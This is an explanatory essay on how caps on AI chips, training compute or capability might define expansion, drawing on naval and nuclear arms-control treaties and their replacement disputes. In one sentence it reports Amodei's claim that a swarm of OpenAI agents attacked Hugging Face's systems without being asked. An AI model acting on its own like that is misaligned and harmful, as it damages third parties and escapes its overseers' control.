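# What Counts as Expansion Under a Cap on AI Compute or Capability

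## What a cap limits and what could count as expansion

A cap on AI development is an agreed upper limit on a measured quantity, such as the number of computer chips a party may own, the amount of computation it may use for one AI system, or the level of skill its systems may reach. States could set a cap by treaty, and legislatures could impose one on companies. The treaty or law must specify both the limit and which later changes use it up. A party under a cap will go on repairing its data centres, improving its software and taking on new users, and some of this will leave it with more powerful AI than it had when it signed. Negotiators of nuclear arms treaties faced the same difficulty with missiles, which wear out and tend to be replaced by better ones. Here, expansion means a change that counts under the rules as using up or exceeding the limit.

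### Chips, training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the number of FLOP measures how much computing someone has done. Developers do this work on AI accelerators, specialised chips that perform a great many operations at once. Analysts commonly use the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia, as a reference chip and convert mixed stocks of hardware into "H100-equivalents". Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

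To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs examples through a network, compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The total FLOP used in this process is the model's training compute. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a long run over a huge body of text and other data that gives the model its general abilities. They then adapt the model to particular kinds of task or behaviour, which is called post-training.

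Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. Each answer takes far less computation than the training run did, but a popular model gives a great many answers. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so counting them doesn't show which they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have inspectors start by determining whether a set of chips is running existing models or training new ones.

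Algorithmic efficiency, the last of the basic concepts, describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers keep finding better ways to arrange a network, select its data and adjust its weights, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their proposed limit when the treaty took effect would be more capable, "potentially much more", than models trained with the same compute at the time of writing.

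### Hardware, work and results

A cap can fall on the hardware a party holds (in FLOP/s), on the work that hardware does (in FLOP), or on the results, meaning what the finished model can do. Hardware and work are linked by simple arithmetic:

FLOP performed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a party owns 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. Together they perform about 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 146 days.

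In this example, a limit on hardware only loosely limits training compute, and vice versa. A hardware cap limits how fast work can proceed, but the party can still complete two and a half runs of that size every year, or use the whole year for a single run of about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its engineers raise utilisation from 40 to 50 percent, the original run takes 117 days without any new chips. A cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on each training run limits the size of a single project but leaves hardware free. Under that cap, a party that doubles its stock to 200,000 chips finishes in 73 days and can start on another model.

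Neither limits how capable a model can be. Two developers who use the same FLOP can end up with models of quite different ability, because their methods and data differ. A cap on capability would directly limit what people worry about, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and would leave a party free to buy chips so long as its models stayed below the line. But it requires a test and an agreed pass mark, which counting FLOP does not. Scher and colleagues choose compute largely because it can be checked, since AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them.

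### The numbers in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four set numerical thresholds: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). Most of these four set two thresholds, prohibiting activity above the higher one and allowing it under supervision between the two. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* require a licence for supervised activity, while the treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's compilation.

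| Proposal | Prohibited: training compute | Prohibited: hardware speed | Licensed or monitored: training compute | Licensed or monitored: hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | none given | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, and modifications that raise capability | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
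| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The lowest and highest limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. On the party's 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes seven hours, and one of 10²⁷ takes 292 days. The lowest limit, from Scher and colleagues, would already have prohibited some open-weight models by 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They defend the low limit as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities and setting the limit too high could cause enormous harm.

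Where a proposal limits both hardware and total computation, it matters which limit a party reaches first. Miotti and Aguirre both set a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Aguirre's limit on hardware speed is ten times higher. At 40 percent utilisation, hardware at Aguirre's limit reaches the FLOP ceiling in about 290 days, so a developer could plausibly reach it. Hardware at Miotti's limit would need almost eight years. Few projects last that long, so under Miotti's figures the hardware limit is the effective constraint. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the hardware limit is the largest group of chips allowed outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the prohibited level. Someone could therefore use them to cheat on a small scale, but would have to pool many such groups to train anything at the prohibited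 scale.

None of the compute figures can stay fixed if the aim is to limit capability, because dangerous abilities need less compute as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold must therefore fall over time. Scher and colleagues try to slow the efficiency gains themselves by restricting research that would make training more efficient. Both groups concede that a party could stay under a fixed FLOP limit and still gain much of the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

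### Why the question became practical in 2026

All four proposals date from 2025 and come from outside the leading AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two of those companies began asking for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and tied this goal to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. His plan had three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, coordinating among companies in democracies, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

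According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the essay also suggested a speed limit on AI self-improvement and likened it to the SALT treaties, the 1970s agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. The comparison is loose because SALT capped stocks of weapons, while a speed limit restrains only the rate of growth, so a party that obeys it can keep growing indefinitely.

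Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It came with news that Anthropic had put off training a model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei repeated that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. The fifth, on pacing the frontier, comes closest to a cap. He described two ways to write it into law, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). One would limit the compute that companies devote to raising capabilities. The other, which he prefers, would block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA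 de frontera*, proposed no values for them.

Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan. They want to limit how far a superintelligence may surpass people, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve. UA.News reports that they suggest measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. So the companies would cap model performance, while the treaty drafts cap chips and FLOP. Even if both camps agree that AI needs a limit, they can disagree about whether a given change breaches it.

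Anthropic's delay raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The company moved the pretraining of its next flagship model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued and, by Amodei's account, will make up some of the lost time, so whether Anthropic stopped expanding during those weeks depends on what one counts. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. That is a fair point about the dates, though the post acknowledges that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

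Governments have moved more slowly. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four items on the agenda: avoiding misunderstandings, good practice in testing advanced models, human control, and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. A capability cap would need shared testing practices, but nothing on the agenda is a limit. When the two presidents met in China in November, they reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. It appears in no written statement, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* traces it to remarks by the American treasury secretary. President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control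 or stifle" the technology.

As of early December 2026, no binding cap on AI compute or capability appears to exist in a treaty or in national law. Amodei's speed limit has no bill text or sponsor, according to techtrenches.dev. OpenAI's plan has no number and no body to enforce it. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, but they don't cap what China may own or build. The definitions are still open, so the parties can settle them before anyone has a particular data centre or model to defend.

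### A party under a freeze

One hypothetical case can test the candidate definitions. A state or company accepts a cap that freezes it at its current level. It owns the 100,000 H100s from the calculation above and one model, which it trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips would have cost about $3 billion at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. They draw about 100 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

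The party would already breach most of the published proposals. Its training run is larger than Scher and Al Ramiah allow, but half the size that Miotti and Aguirre allow. Its chips have a combined peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times Miotti's ceiling and slightly below Aguirre's, if those ceilings apply to everything a party owns. This example assumes that the other signatories accept the starting position and care only about what happens next.

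The party then makes six changes:

1. Some of its chips fail, and it installs identical H100s in their place.
2. It retires H100s that still work and puts newer, faster chips in their racks, one for one.
3. It trains a successor to take over from the old model.
4. Its researchers find a cheaper training method, which reaches the old model's performance with fewer FLOP.
5. It leaves the old model's weights alone and gives the model better tools, such as a search engine, a place to run code, and software that lets it work through a long task in stages.
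6. It runs ten times as many copies of the old model as before, by shifting chips from training to inference or by cutting the cost of each answer.

The party can give an innocent reason for each change. Hardware breaks, old chips waste electricity, and customers want a product that works better and is reliably available. The changes also reinforce one another. Faster chips shorten the successor's training, the more efficient method makes that successor more capable for the same FLOP, and the party can use the extra copies of the old model to research better chips and methods.

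## One-for-one replacement in arms control treaties

A party that replaces a broken H100 with an identical one, or a working H100 with a faster chip, still owns the same number of chips. Negotiators have written rules for such swaps since 1922, covering battleships, missiles, missile defences and uranium centrifuges. This equipment wears out, so a lasting treaty has to allow replacements and specify what must stay equal. Drafters have variously chosen tonnage, launchers, and machines of a single model, and parties were usually free to improve whatever the rules left out.

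### Tons and age: the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a race to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. The text, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), lists by name the ships each power could keep. It limits their eventual replacements to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

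The powers needed a common measure of tonnage, so they chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores and provisions but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A navy could therefore load more fuel, and so sail further, without using up its allowance. The definition applied only to new ships. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the powers avoided an argument over reweighing every fleet.

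Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and lay the keel of the new one after seventeen. With a few listed exceptions, no power could begin building a capital ship before November 1931. Each new ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The owner had to start disabling the old ship by the day its successor was complete and scrap it within eighteen months. If the successor was late, the deadline for disabling the old ship was counted from the laying of the new keel, so a power couldn't keep both by building slowly. A power could immediately replace a ship lost by accident, whatever its age. Each power also had to send the others the dates, displacement and main dimensions of every replacement.

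The minimum age for replacing a ship kept rich navies from scrapping sound ships every few years and buying better ones, which a limit on total tonnage alone would have allowed. A similar rule would stop a party under an AI freeze from retiring chips that still work. Under the tonnage limit, larger ships also meant fewer ships. The United States would keep eighteen capital ships under the treaty, but its limit of 525,000 tons allowed only fifteen of the maximum size.

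Under a separate rule for refits, the powers could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship, but only to protect it from aircraft and submarines, with thicker decks or with bulges along the hull to absorb a torpedo's explosion. The full 3,000 tons was 9 percent of the weight of the 32,600-ton *Maryland* and 14 percent of that of the 21,825-ton *Florida*. With exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship, the powers could not change side armour or the size or number of the main guns.

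Aircraft carriers had their own total limit, but the powers classed every existing carrier as "experimental" and let its owner replace it at any age. Carriers were new and changing quickly, and a rule that ships could be replaced only after twenty years would have left navies stuck with their first designs.

Designers of new capital ships could still improve speed, armour layout and gun aiming. The treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, and navies went on to build many cruisers close to both limits. Restraint on capital ships lasted longer. Britain built the *Nelson* class, the two new battleships that the treaty allowed it (Naval Gazing, 2018). In the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), the parties gave up their right to start replacements between 1931 and 1936. The *Treaty for the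 Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) then raised the age at which a capital ship counted as old to 26 years. By then Japan had given notice to leave the Washington treaty, which ended in December 1936.

### Launchers: the SALT I Interim Agreement

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union used a cruder unit, the missile launcher. Their five-year Interim Agreement of May 1972 came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The launcher for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was usually an underground silo, and for a submarine-launched missile it was a tube in the hull. Each side checked the other with satellites and other remote means, and silos are much easier to count that way than their contents are to measure.

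The SALT I Interim Agreement, reprinted by the National Academies, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Article IV allowed them to modernise and replace their existing missiles and launchers, subject to the other provisions. One provision prohibited converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. Another prohibited "significantly" enlarging silos, which the two delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent of their existing dimensions.

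The United States and the Soviet Union did not initially say whether the 15 percent limit on increases in silo dimensions applied to one dimension or several. A silo that is 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume, and one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more. SALT II, signed in 1979, removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent (the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* has the text).

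Each side could also replace old launchers with new ones on submarines. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. For each launcher added, a country had to retire a land-based launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine, and begin dismantling it when the new submarine started sea trials. The replacement was one for one, but a modern submarine is far harder to find and destroy than an old missile site.

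The two sides also had to define when a launcher counted as retired. A 1974 protocol required each side to dismantle launchers so thoroughly that reactivating one would take about as long as building a new one. The Soviet Union then raised the issue of 177 American launchers for obsolete missiles, according to a Defense Department paper that Connor (1976) forwarded in *SALT Compliance*. The United States had deactivated them by 1966, salvaged all but five and welded the silo lids shut. The United States also complained about new Soviet silos, which the Soviet Union described as control posts for launching missiles from other silos. American analysts came to agree, but worried that the Soviet Union could later convert perhaps 150 of them into launchers. The United States closed the matter in 1977.

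Neither side had to limit how many warheads each missile carried or how accurate it was. The United States was already fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, projected that the programme would increase the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new silos.

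The Soviet Union did the same a few years later. In 1972 it had an estimated 1,618 land-based launchers, finished or under construction, and 740 on modern submarines, or 2,358 in all. Its declaration of June 1979, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 1,398 on land and 950 at sea, or 2,348. The total had barely changed in seven years, and the shift from land to sea is about what the trading rule would produce. But 752 of the launchers in the 1979 count held missiles with MIRVs.

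### The SS-19 dispute

The ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones depended on the word "heavy", which the agreement didn't define. American negotiators had wanted a limit on the number of heavy-missile launchers, a limit on silo size, and a definition that would stop the light Soviet missiles from growing. They got both limits, but the Soviet delegation rejected every numerical definition.

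On the last day of the talks, the Americans therefore issued a unilateral statement. They said they would regard any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side (the Soviet SS-11), and that they expected the Soviets to take this into account. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

By September 1973 American intelligence was following several new Soviet missiles. The CIA believed that two of them, including the SS-19, would need modified silos, as Weiss (1973) reported in *SALT Verification Panel Meeting*. The Pentagon's intelligence agency did not fully agree, and the defence secretary was preparing a warning against relying on the CIA's view. The limit on silo size was the main physical restraint left on light missiles, and it would do little to restrain the new ones if they could fit into silos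 of the permitted size.

By early 1975, the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than the SS-11. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper in the CIA Reading Room, puts the uncertainty in American estimates of missile volume at around ten percent, so there was little doubt that the SS-19 was larger. Yet the Defense Department found that the Soviet Union had broken neither the ban on conversion nor the limit on silo dimensions.

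President Ford had the matter raised anyway, in January 1975, at the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries had set up to discuss compliance. The American side argued that the SS-19 was significantly larger than the SS-11 within the meaning of its 1972 statement. It added that both sides must treat any missile larger than the SS-19 as heavy, which in practice moved the boundary up to the size of the SS-19. The Soviet side replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the negotiators had settled the question in 1972. In April the two sides left the matter to the SALT II talks, where they eventually defined the boundary between light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its targets.

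American officials acknowledged that their statement had not worked. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979, Ambassador Buchheim, who represented the United States on the commission, said that such statements conveyed American intentions but did not bind the Soviets. Another witness, Graybeal, said that the one on the SS-19 "clearly had no effect" and warned the senators that silence from the other side does not mean agreement.

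Critics judged the episode more harshly. A list of alleged Soviet violations and circumventions in the CIA Reading Room puts the replacement of the light SS-11 by the "heavy" SS-19 first among those under the Interim Agreement. According to *Former CIA Analyst Warns of Soviet SALT II Deception*, the analyst, Sullivan, claimed that Soviet negotiators had deceived the Americans in 1972 to protect missiles they were already planning. He may be right that Moscow refused to define "heavy" because it had the SS-19 in mind. But the Soviet delegation refused openly and then rejected the American definition, so the Americans knew about the gap when they signed.

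### The same clause in the ABM Treaty

On the day they signed the Interim Agreement, the two governments also signed a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Article VII of that treaty (text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) permits modernisation and replacement in almost the same words as Article IV of the Interim Agreement. Article VII had a much narrower effect because the treaty's other articles restricted the quality of ABM systems as well as their number.

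The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, with at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers at each (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty also prohibited developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems. A party could replace an interceptor at a permitted site with a better one, but could not modernise by building any of the prohibited types.

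The drafters also saw that a party might improve a system the treaty did not limit until it could do the job of one that it did. They prohibited giving other missiles and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them for that role. In 1973 and 1974 the United States detected what seemed to be the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviet side replied that it was using the radar only to measure the tests, which the treaty allowed. The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the issue in early 1975. The State Department later judged that giving the SA-5 the ability to counter strategic missiles would have required much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system.

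The United States built one site, in North Dakota, and soon closed it. The Soviet Union kept and modernised its system around Moscow. Neither built a nationwide defence while the treaty was in force, and the United States withdrew in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

### The same model only: the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had the strictest replacement rule of the four. It lifted sanctions in return for inspections and limits on Iran's ability to produce nuclear material (The Times of Israel, *After Israeli, US strikes, Europeans hope snapback threats push Iran*). The rule applied to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weakly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can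 be used in a bomb.

For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium at Natanz, its main plant, and all had to be IR-1s, its oldest model. It stored its surplus machines under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). When a centrifuge failed, Iran could replace it with a stored one of the same model. An inspector could therefore match each machine taken from storage to a failed one, without having to judge whether the replacement was better.

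The negotiators insisted that replacements be the same model because they wanted to limit enrichment capacity, which is how much uranium Iran could enrich to a given level in a given time. Capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 machines with a model that did five times the work, it would have had the capacity of 25,300 IR-1s, but inspectors would still have counted 5,060 machines. Iran's interest in better machines was already known, because in 2004 it had admitted importing parts for advanced centrifuges (CNN, *Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts*, 2026). The deal allowed Iran some research on advanced models, in small numbers and on a fixed schedule.

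The rule lasted only as long as the Iran nuclear deal that contained it. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran then dropped the limits in stages, installed advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the deal to restore United Nations sanctions, which took effect that September and include a ban on all enrichment, according to Reporter.gr's *Επαναφέρονται οι κυρώσεις του ΟΗΕ στο Ιράν* ("UN sanctions on Iran return").

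After further fighting in 2026, Vice President Vance announced in June that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, as Arnsdorf and DeYoung reported in *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal*. By November Iran was refusing to resume inspections as long as the United States threatened it. An IAEA report of 13 November estimated that Iran had 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms) of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites, and the agency did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, so the centrifuge rules no longer have any practical effect.

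### Equal number and equal performance

Whether a replacement is like for like depends on what is measured. The SS-19 was an equal replacement for the SS-11 by launcher count, but its volume was much larger. The Interim Agreement controlled little beyond the number of launchers, while the deal with Iran controlled both the number of centrifuges and the performance of each. Limits on warship tonnage fall somewhere between the two. Tonnage is a better guide to fighting power than the number of ships, but it is still rough, because two 35,000-ton ships can differ greatly in speed and gunnery.

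SALT II still counted launchers after the dispute. In a paper on verifying the next round of cuts, the Congressional Research Service (1982) stressed that the treaty's new limits for missiles with MIRVs applied to their launchers and not to the missiles themselves.

There are good reasons to accept a loose replacement rule. Old missiles and ships become unreliable and dangerous to their crews, and an exact copy may be impossible to get once the factory has stopped making that model. A navy replacing a 1911 battleship in 1931 would not have wanted another of the same design. Iran could replace its centrifuges with identical ones because it had just taken thousands of them out of service. A limit on launchers is also practical when inspectors have only satellites to verify it.

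Above all, both sides have to accept the terms. In 1972 the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles and the United States in warheads and bombers, so no single measure of performance would have looked fair to both. According to the American briefing paper, reductions to equal numbers proved unacceptable in the talks, particularly because the United States was ahead in warheads. The paper presents the freeze as a way to stop a rapid Soviet buildup of launchers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department account, gives the rate as about 200 ICBMs a year. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000, although the briefing paper acknowledges that the Soviets may not have intended to increase their total.

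The main criticism is that limiting the number of weapons shifts the competition to their quality. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that a narrowly legal defence of Soviet conduct ignores the political setting in which the sides negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, thought in the 1980s that the United States should expect "a certain amount of chiseling on the spirit of the treaties" while the Soviets complied with their letter. If so, drafters have to write the restrictions that matter into the treaty text.

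The record supports part of the criticism. The Interim Agreement did nothing to slow the race in warheads, though it did not start it, since the American MIRV programme was well under way when Nixon signed. The United States had left warheads uncapped while it was ahead, but the larger Soviet missiles had room for more of them. Edward Rowny, who negotiated for the United States in SALT II, recalled in an interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Edward L. Rowny*, that the Soviet Union came to have about 6,000 ICBM warheads to the American 2,000.

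## How treaties tell a new type of weapon from a modernised one

After the dispute over the SS-19, the two sides tried to define the missile itself and not only its launcher. They listed features that each could measure on the other's missiles, such as length and weight, and set a tolerance for each. A missile outside any one tolerance was a new type; otherwise, it was a modernised version of an old one. Negotiators used this method in SALT II (1979), START I (1991) and New START (2010), but the features and percentages changed each time, depending largely on what a party stood to gain or lose if its missile counted as new.

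### SALT II: one new missile each

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. The U.S. Senate never approved it, so it never came into force, but for several years both governments said they would respect its limits.

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), prohibited both sides from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except for one new light ICBM each. A later missile counted as new if it differed in any one of these ways from the ICBMs that the two sides had flight-tested by 1 May 1979: a different number of stages (the rocket sections that burn and drop away in turn), a switch between liquid and solid propellant in any stage, or a difference of more than 5 percent, in either direction, in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight.

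The rule was harder to get around because the features overlap. A missile that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume, so using the full allowance on both dimensions would normally exceed the limit on launch weight. The fixed date also kept small increases from accumulating. If each version only had to stay within 5 percent of the one before, nine successive versions could have added 55 percent.

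The drafters made an exception for missiles carrying fewer warheads or decoys than before. Such a missile could be more than 5 percent lighter without counting as a new type, so a party that reduced a missile's load did not use up the one new type it was allowed. No existing type could carry more re-entry vehicles than its owner had already tested on it, so the SS-19 was limited to six.

The permitted new ICBM had no earlier version to serve as a baseline, so its owner had to establish one through testing. The number of stages and the propellants were fixed from the first launch. The dimensions and weights could change until the twenty-fifth launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. During the last twelve of those launches, each dimension or weight could vary by no more than 10 percent. From then on, the missile had to stay within 5 percent of the values at the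 end of the series. These rules let engineers correct a design during development without letting them use the same allowance for a second design later.

The negotiators banned one existing missile, the SS-16, outright instead of using percentages. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy it, or make its third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device that aimed the re-entry vehicle.

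### Features that outsiders could measure

As under SALT I, each party had to monitor the other from a distance using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, radars and listening stations, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites can photograph missiles, their containers and their silos, which helps analysts estimate the missiles' length and diameter.

Weight is harder to measure from a distance, so the parties relied on telemetry, the instrument readings that a missile broadcasts to its engineers during a test flight. If analysts know the engine's thrust and the missile's acceleration, they can divide the first by the second to get the missile's mass. A sudden drop in mass shows that a stage has fallen away.

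A party could defeat this method by encrypting the broadcast. SALT II generally allowed encryption but prohibited it "whenever such denial impedes verification". This left each side to judge which readings the other needed. According to *SALT Shakers*, a press article in the CIA's files, the wording was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt. A more specific rule would also have required the United States to reveal which signals it could intercept.

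SALT II set no limit on a missile's accuracy or on the design of its warheads, although both affect what the missile can destroy. The text gives no reason, but a likely one is that such limits would have been hard to check. An observer who sees where a test warhead lands may not know where it was aimed. Accuracy also depends heavily on sensors and software inside the missile, which engineers can replace without changing its length, weight or number of stages. A warhead's design is hidden inside the re-entry vehicle, and neither side would have wanted the other to look. Even under New START, which did allow inspections, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could still count them. Both sides probably also wanted to keep improving accuracy. Under SALT II, a party could fit a far more accurate guidance system to every missile it owned without making any of them a new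 type.

Where they could, the drafters limited something visible that was related to the hidden quality. They banned re-entry vehicles lighter than the lightest already tested on the same type of multiple-warhead missile, because a missile could carry more of the lighter ones. They also limited how many aiming and release manoeuvres a missile could make in a test. A manoeuvre counted even if the missile released nothing, so a party could not use a missile carrying ten warheads to practise delivering fourteen.

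For bombers, the negotiators used visible differences instead of percentages. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so new paint would not have been enough. The Soviet Union had thirty-one Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

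### The SS-25 dispute

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of developing two new ICBMs when SALT II allowed one. It accepted the multiple-warhead SS-24 as the permitted missile and objected to the single-warhead SS-25. In October 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called this an "unquestionable violation" of Soviet assurances (*Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*, Los Angeles Times). A Soviet spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, replied that no deployment had breached SALT II (*Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*, Los Angeles Times).

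Moscow said that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, ten times the permitted difference. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article of the time, reports both claims.

The comparison depends as much on the older missile's throw-weight as on the newer one's. Suppose the United States put the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. For the SS-25's throw-weight to be within 5 percent of the SS-13's, the SS-13's would have to be at least 143. So if the American figure for the SS-25 was right, the Soviet claim could be true only if the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight by about 30 percent.

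A disagreement about what counts towards throw-weight could produce an error that large. SALT II defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, decoys and other aids for penetrating defences, and any self-contained mechanism or "other appropriate devices" for aiming and releasing the re-entry vehicles. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an American commentary on START I, the SS-25 has a self-contained mechanism of this kind even though it carries only one warhead.

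Two hypothetical missiles each carry a 500-kilogram re-entry vehicle and 250 kilograms of aiming equipment. In the older missile the equipment is built into the last stage, and in the newer one it separates and flies on with the re-entry vehicle. An analyst who counts the aiming equipment only when it separates gets throw-weights of 500 and 750 kilograms, a difference of 50 percent. One who counts it on both missiles gets 750 kilograms for each. The example shows how the choice of what to include could decide whether a missile was new, though the weights are not those of the SS-13 and SS-25.

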